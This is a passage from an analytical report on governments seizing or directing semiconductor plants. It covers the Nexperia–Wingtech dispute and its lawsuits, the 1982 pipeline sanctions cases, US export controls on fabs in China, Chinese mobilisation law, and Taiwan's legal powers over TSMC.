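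### What the Chinese unit can make on its own

The Chinese unit had the opposite problem, a large packaging plant and few wafers. It reserved capacity at local suppliers for 2026 and sped up its testing of wafers from WingSkySemi, the Shanghai wafer maker that Nexperia's suspended chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, controls. (The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government's semiconductor seizure* reported both steps.)

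At a product launch in Shanghai on 23 August 2026, the unit announced chips made on 12-inch wafers. Nexperia's European fabs use 6-inch and 8-inch wafers. The unit's chief executive, John Chang, said it had delivered more than 40 billion chips in 11 months without a quality incident. The state newspaper China Daily reported the unit's claims in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). No independent test or audit of them seems to be public, but other figures allow a rough check.

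Nexperia says it ships more than 110 billion products a year. At 70%, Dongguan's share over 11 months would have been about 71 billion, so even if the 40 billion figure is right, the unit delivered little more than half as much as before. Revenue at its owner, Wingtech, suggests that business was weaker still. Wingtech took in 535 million yuan (about $80 million) in the third quarter of 2026, according to *荷兰法院部分驳回请求* (黄, 2026). At the claimed average pace, the unit would have delivered about 11 billion chips that quarter, for at most 0.7 cents each, while Nexperia as a whole earned nearly 1.9 cents per chip in 2025. The unit may have sold cheaper types or charged only for packaging, or its deliveries may have slowed as its wafers ran out. Industry insiders also told Yicai Global that competitors had probably taken some of its customers.

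China Daily described the 12-inch wafer production at Nexperia's Chinese unit as mass production. A month later, the unit's head made a more modest claim, telling Yicai Global that the wafers had reached "risk production" in July and August, the stage at which a fab makes chips for sale before it has fully proved the process. The unit's claim that each 12-inch wafer yields 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as an 8-inch one is believable, because a 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area.

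**Quality.** Most of the 40 billion chips cannot have come from the new 12-inch wafers, which the unit was making only in small batches before July. Good results with older wafers would therefore be little evidence that the 12-inch chips are reliable, and many of these have to last 15 years in a car. The Dutch headquarters warned customers in October 2025 that it could not guarantee the quality of anything leaving Dongguan, but by then it was competing with the unit and had no access to the plant.

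Chang put local production at close to 100%. This is a share, so a plant can reach it while running at half capacity. Nexperia's Chinese unit expected its three main product lines to have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026, and its Wuxi plant was trying out products that Nexperia normally packages in Malaysia and the Philippines. *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) describes separate Chinese and European supply chains emerging. The unit clearly seems to be moving toward independence, even if it exaggerates its progress.

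### The claims in court

Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan in May 2026, along with Nexperia's Dutch holding company, its equipment business ITEC and three senior managers. Wingtech argues that they broke China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law by carrying out the Dutch measures. The law allows Chinese companies to sue those who apply discriminatory foreign restrictions. Wingtech is provisionally claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in damages. It also wants the defendants to get the Amsterdam inquiry called off or, failing that, to transfer all the shares in Nexperia to it for free.

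On 28 August the Dongguan court froze the Dutch companies' stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth about 2.14 billion yuan, until August 2029. Nexperia called the freeze routine and pointed out that it had already lost control of the five companies, according to Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026). If Wingtech won its damages claim, however, it could ask the court to sell the stakes or transfer them to it as payment. A transfer would give Wingtech direct ownership of the plants it already controls, but the stakes would cover only about a quarter of the claim.

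On 2 November the same court barred Nexperia's foreign companies from disposing of disputed shares, patents and other important assets. The Amsterdam court responded in its 11 November ruling by telling Wingtech not to use that order to block sales or the search for investors. It ordered Wingtech to withdraw its demands about the inquiry and the shares, but not its claim for damages. Wingtech calls the ruling an anti-suit injunction, meaning an order by a court in one country not to pursue a case in another. There is no public sign that Wingtech has dropped the two demands.

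A separate dispute concerns the group's patents and trademarks, which the Dutch company owns. The high court of Jiangsu province limited the Dutch company's ability to enforce them against the Chinese unit and fined the Dutch company 58 million yuan for not fully complying. On 2 November a court in The Hague barred the Chinese unit from relying on the Jiangsu ruling within the EU. Nexperia presented this as a victory. According to 黄's summary of Wingtech's stock exchange filing, the judges also refused to extend the ban worldwide and rejected Nexperia's trademark claims.

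Nexperia later demanded $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese unit for running part of the group outside its control since October 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Nexperia accuses them of breaking internal agreements and building a competing supply chain. The sum is well above the $1.18 billion in one-off losses, so Nexperia would presumably have to prove lost business as well.

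| Claim or order | Where | Amount | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingtech against Nexperia and its managers | Dongguan | 8 billion yuan | Accepted in May 2026; no judgment reported |
| Freeze on Nexperia's and ITEC's Chinese stakes | Dongguan | 2.14 billion yuan | In force until August 2029 |
| Nexperia against Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese unit | Amsterdam | $2 billion | Announced in November 2026; Wingtech said on 4 November that nobody had formally served it |
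| Wingtech against the Dutch state | Investment treaty | Up to $8 billion | Notice given in October 2025; no filed case publicly known |

Wingtech rejected the allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit and said that, as far as it knew, the court had not yet registered the case (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

China and the Netherlands have no treaty on recognising each other's civil judgments, so each court can do little beyond dividing the property in its own country, which largely confirms the existing split. Wingtech has less time than its opponents, which gives it a reason to settle before the courts have finished. Its auditor could not access the foreign subsidiaries' books and so would not approve the company's 2025 accounts. The Shanghai exchange may delist Wingtech if the same happens with the 2026 accounts.

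### How an investment treaty claim works

The Chinese lawsuit is against Nexperia and its managers. Wingtech can seek compensation from the Dutch state under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands. Such treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim against a government before arbitrators instead of in that government's courts. The investor and the state usually choose one arbitrator each, and a third chairs the tribunal.

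Wingtech notified the Dutch foreign and economic ministries of a dispute on 15 October 2025, which started a six-month settlement period. Sterling (2026) reported in *Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure* that Wingtech wanted up to $8 billion and that the case would go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. The settlement period ended in April 2026. Wingtech was still preparing its case in May, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. It does not appear to have filed the case since, although filings can take a while to become public.

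Wingtech seems to qualify as a protected investor under the treaty, which protects companies set up and based in one country that invest in the other, and counts shares as an investment. The treaty has applied since August 2004, and the Dutch government's treaty database records no termination in its entry for the *Agreement on encouragement and reciprocal protection of investments* (2001). The Dutch government might object that the treaty doesn't cover Wingtech's shares in Nexperia because Wingtech holds them through Yuching, a Hong Kong company. But the treaty covers "every kind of asset", so this objection may well fail.

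**Was it expropriation?** The treaty allows expropriation only if it is in the public interest, follows domestic legal procedures, does not discriminate and is compensated. The text published in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Verdrag inzake de bevordering en de wederzijdse bescherming van investeringen*, 2002) applies the same conditions to "other similar measures", which would include indirect expropriation. Tribunals ask whether the investor has lost substantially all the use or control of its investment. Chen and Wang rely on *Metalclad v. Mexico*, in which an American company won compensation in 2000 because the authorities had prevented it from opening a waste site it had built. Wingtech's loss was less complete, since Nexperia kept operating at a profit before one-off items.

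Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?* doubts that the minister's order alone was enough to support a claim, because he had not used it to block any particular decision. The court's measures went further. Under international law a state is responsible for the acts of its courts as well as its ministers, so Wingtech could complain about both. But tribunals are reluctant to second-guess courts, and usually look for something like a grossly unfair trial before holding the state liable. The Amsterdam court suspended Zhang within about a day but held a hearing a few days later.

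Wingtech's better argument may be that it was treated unfairly, because it would not have to show that it lost nearly everything. The treaty promises "fair and equitable treatment" and forbids unreasonable or discriminatory measures against the management of an investment. Wingtech could say that no investor would have expected a minister to use a 1952 law about wartime supplies to control patents and staffing. Wolters Kluwer agrees that the order stretched the law, but notes that the law already existed when Wingtech invested. Past tribunals have also required more than a legal mistake, such as blatant disregard for the law or bad faith. Wingtech could also argue that the order broke the treaty's promise of free transfers out of the country, but this is less promising because the minister was more worried about machines and know-how than dividends.

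Many newer treaties have an exception for national security, but this one does not. The Netherlands would have to rely on the general rule of necessity, which excuses a breach only if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. China's export ban supports the Dutch case by showing how dangerous the dependence was. But a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency, and Wingtech would argue that the Netherlands did, because the ban followed the Dutch order.

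If Wingtech proves expropriation, the treaty entitles it to the market value of its investment just before the measure, plus interest. The $8 billion it wants is about twice what it paid for Nexperia and 24 times Nexperia's 2024 profit of $331 million. Wingtech still owns the shares and controls the Chinese plants. For unfair treatment, it could recover only the losses that the treatment caused. Onno Hennis, a lawyer quoted by Techzine, thinks Wingtech is unlikely to get the full amount, partly because the Dutch government can argue that the court's measures, rather than the minister's order, caused the damage. China's ban and the dispute over wafers make it even harder to trace the losses to one cause.

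If Wingtech won an award of money against the Netherlands, courts in countries that have joined the ICSID Convention would have to treat it as a final judgment of their own. They couldn't reopen the merits, though an ICSID committee can annul an award for serious faults in the process. Wingtech could then try to seize Dutch state property that serves a commercial purpose, but not embassies or warships. It probably wouldn't need to, because the Netherlands has good reason to be seen to pay its debts. Wingtech couldn't use this route to enforce an order to give back control of Nexperia, because the courts' duty to enforce covers only money. Cases also commonly take several years.

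Not all other chipmakers would have this option. If the US seized TSMC's Arizona fab, TSMC could not bring such a claim as a Taiwanese company, because the US has no such treaty with Taiwan. It would have to rely on American courts and the Fifth Amendment. Samsung could challenge a seizure in Texas under the trade agreement between the US and South Korea, but if the US government invoked its essential security, the agreement would require the tribunal to accept the government's word.

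### Did the order protect Europe's supply or disrupt it?

Karremans wanted to stop Nexperia's technology and production from leaving Europe, and the intervention seems to have done that. The Hamburg and Manchester fabs are still running, the Dutch company still owns the patents, and it is investing in plants outside China. If Zhang meant to close or shrink the European sites, Europe kept much that it would otherwise have lost. Whether Zhang meant to do so is uncertain because the minister's evidence is still secret.

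The order did much worse at keeping chips available, its legal purpose. Nexperia's customers were receiving chips before 30 September 2025, and many were not a month later. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech May Seek USD8 Billion in Damages Over Nexperia Control Dispute* reported that China's commerce ministry calls the Dutch intervention the root cause of the dispute. The ministry chose to impose the export ban, so the Dutch minister is not solely to blame, but he should have expected some retaliation against a company that finished most of its products in China. He told parliament in December 2025 that he "could certainly have handled things differently".

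The order may also have hastened what worried him most, that China would no longer need European wafers. After headquarters cut off the supply, the Chinese unit had every reason to find its own wafers, and within a year it was selling chips made from a type that Nexperia's European fabs can't produce. Europe has also become less dependent on China by moving packaging to Malaysia and the Philippines, but car production and sales were lost in the process.

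Leaving Nexperia alone might not have avoided the shortage. The US rule would still have cut the company off from American suppliers, at least until the truce in November. The directors might have gone to court anyway, and China might have retaliated over Zhang's suspension alone. In December 2025, a month after the Dutch minister suspended his order, China's commerce ministry was still demanding that the directors withdraw their case. The court's officials argue that returning control to Wingtech now would seriously endanger the business because of export controls in several countries, Evertiq reported.

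On the public evidence, the order probably helped keep technology in Europe and brought on a shortage that might otherwise have come later or not at all. The minister could have limited the shortage by getting carmakers to stockpile chips and by paying for packaging lines outside China before he acted. That would have taken months, and he believed Zhang was already moving money and know-how out of the company.

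## Opposite orders from two governments: the 1982 pipeline dispute and foreign chip plants in China

A government can order a chip plant on its territory to deliver goods that another government forbids the plant's owner to supply. The best-known conflict of this kind was in 1982, when a French factory obeyed the French government and lost access to American goods and technology. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC could face the same choice at their plants in China, which need a steady supply of American machines and parts.

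### Compressors for a Soviet pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was using a lot of European equipment to build a pipeline that would let it sell Siberian gas to Western Europe. In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law to crush the trade union Solidarity. President Ronald Reagan, who held the Soviet Union responsible, barred American companies from supplying the pipeline. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences, even under contracts they had already signed.

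One of these companies was Dresser France, almost wholly owned by Dresser Industries of Dallas, Texas. Dresser France had agreed to supply 21 gas compressors built with its parent's technology (Appleton, 1984, *Dresser Industries*). In August, when the first three were ready, the French government requisitioned the company's services. The company had to deliver, and employees who disobeyed the order risked civil and criminal penalties, but France did not take over the factory.

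A Soviet ship left for Riga with the three compressors on 26 August. Two hours later the US Commerce Department requested an order denying Dresser France all export privileges, and an official granted it the same day. The order barred the company from any transaction involving American goods or technical data, and its parent shut it out of a computer in Pittsburgh that held design information. Twelve days later the department narrowed the order to oil and gas equipment. This probably helped Dresser France little, because it mainly made compressors and pumps for that industry.

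Other European governments also wanted the contracts filled. Britain legally required its companies to honour them, and Italy promised that its companies would, according to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*. The US then denied export privileges to companies in Italy, Scotland and West Germany that had shipped turbines containing rotors made by General Electric or under its licence. The ban also affected a Japanese deal to supply oil equipment, but the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the Japanese appeared willing to comply.

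### The arguments in Washington

Dresser had sued the US government on 23 August, three days before the ship sailed, according to a court order by Judge Joyce Hens Green. It argued that the US could not regulate a French company's exports from France, or control technology that the company had received years earlier without agreeing to such limits. It also argued that the US should not punish it for something France had forced it to do.

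The US government answered that Dresser France was effectively American because Americans owned and controlled it. It also said that licensed technology still belonged to the American parent and so remained under US control. It accused the company of encouraging France to issue its order and of making no real effort to get out of it. An executive of the Dresser group had testified that he could have told the French company to obey either government.

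The ownership argument was awkward for the US. In June 1982, in a job discrimination case, the Supreme Court had treated a Japanese company's New York subsidiary as American because it was incorporated there. By the same reasoning, Dresser France was a French company. The European Community's *EC Comments* called the US rules unlawful under international law. The argument about licensed technology has lasted better, and US export controls now rely heavily on a version of it.

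American courts never decided whether US law reached Dresser France. They twice refused to suspend the penalties, applying the usual test for temporary relief. On 13 November 1982 Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions, citing an understanding with the allies about stricter trade with the Soviet Union, though France denied being part of any such agreement.

Appleton calls the sanctions an overwhelming failure. Soviet gas was reaching France through the new pipeline by early 1984. The loss of American parts caused difficulties at first, because General Electric had delivered only 23 sets of rotors for a project that needed more than 100 turbines. But the French company Alsthom had a licence to make the rotors, and the Soviet Union was developing its own turbine. The ban might have worked much better if the only rotor factory had been in the US.

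### Two cases in European courts

France had dealt with a similar conflict in 1965 without a government requisition. Quimbee's case summary *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy* explains that the truck maker Berliet had ordered trailers for export to China, then under a US embargo, from Fruehauf-France, which was majority-owned by Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit. The US Treasury told the parent to have the contract cancelled, but Berliet was the subsidiary's biggest customer and threatened it with a damages claim that could have ruined it.

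The French directors, a minority on the board, asked a court for help, and it appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and carry out the contract. In May 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal approved the appointment, reasoning that the survival of the company and its more than 600 jobs mattered more than the wishes of its majority owner. The US did not punish Fruehauf Corporation because it accepted that the parent had lost control. The Amsterdam court used a similar remedy at Nexperia sixty years later.

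The second case came from the pipeline embargo. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell a French customer 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect ground vibrations, for delivery to the Soviet Union. According to Quimbee, Sensor then told the customer that it could not deliver because of the US embargo. The customer sued in The Hague.

In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, decided on 17 September 1982, the Dutch judge considered three grounds on which the US might claim authority over the sale:

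- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, but Sensor was Dutch because it was set up under Dutch law.
- **Protection of the state.** A state may act against foreign conduct that threatens its security or creditworthiness. The judge found that the embargo served foreign policy instead.
- **Effects.** A state may act against foreign conduct that directly harms it at home, and selling geophones to the Soviet Union did not do that to the US.

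The judge ordered Sensor to deliver by 18 October or pay 10,000 guilders for each day of delay. The ruling meant that Sensor could not use the embargo as an excuse in a Dutch court, but it did not stop the US from punishing Sensor or its parent.

### Control of the plant and control of its supplies

These cases suggest that the government of the country where a plant is located can usually make the plant deliver, while the other government can punish the parent company and cut off supplies. The evidence is limited because all the host countries were friendly to the US and had independent courts. The US also had reasons to avoid escalating disputes with its allies, and those reasons would not apply in a war with China.

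The outcome also depends on what the government requisitions. Dresser France only had to load finished compressors onto a ship, but a fab needs spare parts, chemicals, software and visits from service engineers to keep making chips. A government can therefore count on getting chips it requisitions from a warehouse, while a requisitioned production line may make fewer each month.

### How US law follows a foreign-made chip

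In 1982 the US claimed control because of who owned a company or had licensed its technology. The foreign direct product rule, which the US has greatly expanded since 2020, depends on how a product was made and where it is going. There are several versions of the rule, but each has two basic tests:

1. **Production.** The product comes directly from certain US technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does.
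2. **Destination.** The product is going to a country, company or use that the rule covers.

If a product meets both tests, its seller needs a US licence, even if the seller has no American owner, factory or employee. Almost every advanced fab uses American machines, so its chips usually meet the first test. The rule can also cover sales within China, so SK hynix may need American permission to sell memory from its Wuxi plant to a customer in the same city.

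The US used the rule against Huawei in 2020. That September, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, then one of its largest customers. In 2023 the US fined the American company Seagate $300 million for selling foreign-made hard drives to Huawei. Taiwan had not ordered TSMC to keep supplying Huawei. The rule's success at stopping sales is therefore weak evidence that it would work against a government prepared to requisition the goods.

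Since December 2024 the rule has covered HBM going to China. Ordinary DRAM is much less restricted, but a seller may need a licence if the buyer is on certain parts of the US Entity List or if the memory is for a supercomputer. The US defines a supercomputer by its total computing power within a given space, and a large military AI cluster would very likely qualify.

### American machines for plants in China

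Separate US rules control the machines going into Chinese fabs. When the US introduced its broad chip controls in October 2022, it gave Samsung and SK hynix a waiver for their plants in China. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that the US made the waiver permanent a year later by updating the companies' status as "validated end-users", which let suppliers ship approved equipment without a licence for each order. TSMC's plant in Nanjing had the same status.

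In August 2025 the US withdrew this authorization, calling it a loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the Samsung and SK hynix plants from the list, effective 31 December. Fortune (2025) reported that American officials had told TSMC that its Nanjing plant would also lose its status. The bureau expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year and estimated that filling them in would take a total of 495 hours, or about half an hour each.

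The US softened the change just before it took effect by granting Samsung and SK hynix annual licences for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. IBS Electronics, a parts supplier, noted that TSMC received one for its Nanjing plant. The licences limit how much equipment the companies can bring in. The Commerce Department had said it would let the plants keep operating but did not intend to approve expansions or technology upgrades.

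| Plant | Owner | Main products | Possible use in an AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuxi | SK hynix | DRAM | Main memory in servers |
| Dalian | SK hynix | NAND flash memory | Data storage |
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND flash memory | Data storage |
| Nanjing | TSMC | Older processors, mostly 16 and 28 nanometres | Supporting chips |

*美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026) reported on 9 December that Samsung and SK hynix had not yet received their equipment permits for 2027. An annual permit gives the US more leverage than a permanent one because officials can let it expire without revoking anything. But the companies still seem to expect their plants to have a future. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported that both were increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. They may also be buying what they can while they still have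 permission.

The US can also lose investment by using this leverage. SK hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory plants in New York State and hoped to pay for them partly by expanding production in Dalian. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported that Solidigm's executives had met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since August without getting approval for the equipment. The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported that Solidigm dropped the New York plan in early December. A weaker NAND market also contributed to the decision.

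A US bill called the MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on equipment sales to China. 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, expected the bill to burden the South Korean plants but also slow their Chinese competitors. 권 reported that the text published on 8 December exempts existing plants owned and operated by companies based outside China and other countries of concern. If Chinese officials took over the Wuxi plant, it would presumably lose this exemption, and Dutch and Japanese suppliers might have to stop serving it too.

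### What Beijing could requisition

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state put the civilian economy to military use. The Standing Committee of the national legislature decides on mobilisation when China's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is threatened (Lexis China, *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2010). If the threat is direct and urgent, the government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can act before the committee decides, reporting to it at the same time.

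Once China has mobilised, the 2010 law lets officials requisition facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that organisations own or use. That covers a foreign-owned fab, its machines and the chips in its warehouse. A national commission can also issue directives to businesses (Library of Congress, 2010). The law does not give China authority over SK hynix's factories or employees in South Korea.

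China revised the law in August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October (China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026)). It has 82 articles, ten more than before. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) finds that the revision significantly expands the law's scope, so the revision is unlikely to have weakened the power to requisition. The new version also adds threats to China's "development interests" as grounds for mobilisation. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) describes these wider grounds as the key change and connects the law mainly with a war over Taiwan.

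The new wording, if read broadly, might allow China to mobilise if foreign export controls cut off its supply of AI chips. But the change may be smaller than it looks, since China's National Defense Law has used the same phrase since 2021. A formal mobilisation would alarm foreign investors and other governments, so in peacetime China would have good reason to start with informal requests, as it did with its own memory makers in 2026.

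China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) provides for fair compensation for "direct economic losses" from a requisition. SK hynix could expect payment for chips that officials took, but might get nothing for lost customers or lost access to American equipment. It could also bring a claim under China's investment treaty with South Korea.

### The penalty for obeying foreign restrictions

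A company that refuses a Chinese order because of US law may also break China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. The law forbids organisations from carrying out, or helping to carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies. Victims can sue for damages, as Wingtech has done against Nexperia, and ask a court to order the company to stop.

The law doesn't set a fixed fine for obeying foreign restrictions, so the cost would depend mainly on the damages. Officials can separately freeze the property of people or organisations involved in discriminatory measures, refuse them visas and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. The revised Foreign Trade Law, which took effect in March 2026, gave the government more tools for trade disputes, according to Reuters' *China Revises Laws to Bolster Ability to Wage Trade War* (2025).

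China has used these powers selectively, because it wants foreign chipmakers to stay. When the US withdrew the standing permissions in 2025, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, criticised the US for using export controls as a tool, but China does not appear to have punished Samsung, SK hynix or TSMC for accepting the annual licences that replaced them. A company also has some room to hide its motives. If SK hynix refused a Chinese customer's order, the customer would find it harder to win damages if the company said it had no spare capacity than if it cited US law.

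### An order for military AI memory

Suppose China mobilises during a crisis over Taiwan and orders SK hynix's Wuxi subsidiary to supply memory for a military data centre with 100,000 accelerators. The data centre would need ordinary DRAM for its servers and HBM for its accelerators.

The ordinary memory is easy to obtain. If each server holds eight accelerators and 2,000 gigabytes of DRAM, and each wafer yields 1,000 good 2-gigabyte chips, the 12,500 servers would need 12,500 wafers. A plant that finishes 6,000 wafers a day, which is close to industry estimates, would produce them in about two days. Because DRAM is a standard product, officials could also take chips that SK hynix had made for other customers. They could not do this as easily at TSMC's Nanjing plant, where each wafer carries a particular customer's design.

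The HBM would be much harder to supply, because Wuxi doesn't make any. SK hynix would have to ship it from South Korea, where a Chinese order has no force, and would need a US licence to do so. Converting Wuxi to HBM would probably require help from engineers in South Korea. The South Korean government restricts exports of advanced memory technology, so the company would then have to obey a third government.

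The Wuxi subsidiary has to obey China, because Chinese officials can enter the plant and punish its managers. The parent has to obey South Korea and cannot afford to ignore the US. For the ordinary DRAM, SK hynix would have something to lose either way:

| | If Wuxi delivers the DRAM | If Wuxi refuses |
|---|---|---|
| China | Pays for the chips and leaves the plant with SK hynix | Takes the chips or the plant; may punish managers and freeze property |
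| US | May fine the company, end its equipment licence or put the plant on the Entity List | Has no reason to punish the company |
| SK hynix's main loss | American parts and machines, and possibly other customers | Control of the plant and its sales in China |

The US can fine the seller up to twice the value of such a sale. At an assumed $10 a gigabyte, 25 million gigabytes would be worth $250 million, so the fine could reach $500 million. That would hurt SK hynix less than losing a plant that makes a large share of its DRAM. Individuals who deliberately break US export controls also risk up to 20 years in prison, which would worry executives who travel to the US.

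The company could argue that China had forced it to deliver. The Dresser case suggests that this argument would work only if SK hynix could show that it had resisted. It would help if its managers in South Korea objected in writing, applied for a US licence and avoided anything that looked like asking for the Chinese order. SK hynix would have a stronger defence if officials took the chips from the warehouse themselves than if its own staff packed and shipped them.

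Losing American supplies would probably not stop the Wuxi plant immediately. In October 2022, American equipment makers withdrew their engineers from YMTC, China's largest NAND maker, because of new US controls. YMTC postponed some of its expansion, but it kept its existing lines running and later grew again, partly with Chinese machines. Wuxi might have more trouble because it would also lose its parent's help. Even so, China would get the two days' output it wanted long before a shortage of parts could stop the plant.

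The US could also threaten to cut off SK hynix's factories in South Korea, which would be much worse for the company. Carrying out that threat would endanger much of Nvidia's HBM supply, so it would be hard to believe. The US would more likely punish only the Wuxi plant, as it punished Dresser France but left its Texas parent in business.

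## TSMC: what Taiwan could order and what an invader could use

Taiwan's government is the only one that can lawfully send officials into TSMC's main fabs. In a war it could requisition their output, but it does not appear to have ever told TSMC what to make. An invader could stop everyone else from getting TSMC's chips far more easily than it could use the fabs itself. It would probably get few advanced chips from captured fabs, because much of what they need to run comes from other countries.

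### What Taiwanese law allows

| Power | When the government can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Requisition | War, imminent war or another emergency, after a presidential decree | The decree lapses if the legislature rejects it |
| Export permits | At any time, for listed strategic goods | They can hold chips back but can't make TSMC produce any |
| Approval of foreign investment by Taiwanese companies | When TSMC wants to build or move a process abroad | It doesn't cover production in Taiwan |
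| Shareholding | At board and shareholder meetings | About 6.4% of the shares and one of ten board seats |

**Requisition** is the only power that would let the government take chips. The National Defense Act allows the cabinet and its agencies to requisition goods, facilities and labour when war has broken out or is about to. Mobilization starts when the president issues an emergency decree, according to training slides from the defence ministry.

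The cabinet must approve the decree, and the president must send it to the legislature within ten days. According to a 2024 version of the slides, it can deal only with an emergency that existing laws don't cover and that leaves no time to pass new ones. Wanting chips for a national AI project would probably not qualify. Opposition parties have held a majority in the legislature since 2024, so a president could not count on it to approve a decree.

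Taiwan's regulation on requisitions for drills lists machinery, chemicals, warehouses, research sites, and "other" goods and facilities. The mobilization rules don't seem to mention fabs, but the "other" category could presumably include a fab and its wafers.

许 described the wartime procedure in a 2010 article for a defence ministry journal. A military unit issues the order at least ten days in advance, and local officials deliver it to the owner at least five days in advance. In an urgent case, troops may take the goods immediately and supply the paperwork within three days.

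許 also found that the mobilization rules set no penalty for refusing a wartime requisition. Officials could still take finished chips from a warehouse, but they would have trouble making anyone run a production line. But breaking a wartime supply contract with the military is punishable by one to seven years in prison. The government would therefore have a stronger claim on TSMC's output if the company had signed such a contract before the crisis.

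In 2023 the defence ministry acknowledged that the mobilization act lacked a legal basis for wartime expropriation, Taipei Times (2023) reported. The ministry drafted amendments, but people worried about their civil liberties, and it conceded that the changes needed more public discussion (Ministry of National Defense, 2023). The 2024 slides list no amendment after 2019. These gaps would matter little during an invasion but more in a long blockade, when the courts would still be open and TSMC's shareholders could sue.

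Taiwan has recently requisitioned an industry's output. At the start of the Covid pandemic in 2020, the government banned exports of face masks, took over the output of the country's mask factories and rationed it. It also paid for new machines, and production rose from about 2 million masks a day to nearly 20 million within a few months. Increasing production of AI accelerators would be much harder, because new fabs take years to build and existing ones already run day and night.

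Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic technology. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of companies that Taiwanese exporters need a permit to supply. That September it announced permit requirements for chips going to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, but it suspended them two days later.

Until recently, Taiwan's export controls were looser than US controls. In June 2026, Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime (Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China*, 2026). Its leaders were uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world (The Business Times, *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China*, 2026). By November, the economics ministry planned to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule as part of a trade agreement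 with the US (Chuang, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, 2026).

TSMC needs approval from Taiwan's government for large investments abroad. In the early 2000s the government let it build a fab in Shanghai, but only with older technology, and in December 2020 it approved the first $3.5 billion for Arizona. In 2025 the legislature strengthened the government's approval powers, partly to keep TSMC's newest process in Taiwan.

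Under the "N-1" rule, a fab abroad must be at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. TSMC could therefore make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona once it was producing 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. In late 2025 officials discussed a two-generation gap, which would have further delayed advanced production in Arizona. The rule keeps more of the most advanced production in Taiwan, where the government could requisition it, but it doesn't determine who gets the chips.

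**Shareholding.** The state's National Development Fund owns about 6.4% of TSMC. Its representative on the board can ask questions and argue for the government's view, but the other nine directors can outvote him, and seven of them are independent.

The government does not appear to have used any of these powers to direct TSMC's production. It came closest in 2021, when it asked, but did not order, the company to help carmakers. New US rules led to the clearest recent change in TSMC's output. They took effect on 19 November 2026, and TSMC decided to halt some Chinese orders for chips of 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

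### Why Taiwan leaves TSMC alone

TSMC says its mission is to be the "trusted technology and capacity provider" of its industry. Its customers hand over their designs years in advance and mostly have no second source. If Taiwan's government took a month of Nvidia's wafers in peacetime, Nvidia, Apple and AMD would all have to consider who might lose wafers next. They could not leave quickly, but they would have a strong reason to pay Intel and Samsung to become real alternatives.

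Shareholders would also object. Foreigners hold more than 70% of the shares, and a forced diversion of output could cause the share price to fall sharply. Taiwanese savers would lose money too, because TSMC makes up a large part of Taiwan's stock market.

Foreign governments could respond more directly by stopping American, Dutch and Japanese companies from supplying and servicing TSMC's machines. Roughly three-quarters of TSMC's revenue comes from North American customers. Taiwan also relies on the US for most of its weapons and hopes for American help in a war, so it has strong reasons to avoid a dispute over Nvidia's chips.

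These restraints would be weaker in an invasion, when the government would be fighting for its survival. But its army would need things like missiles, fuel and food more urgently than AI accelerators. If the government did want accelerators, it could take finished ones from local warehouses and server plants.

### Do the chips protect Taiwan?

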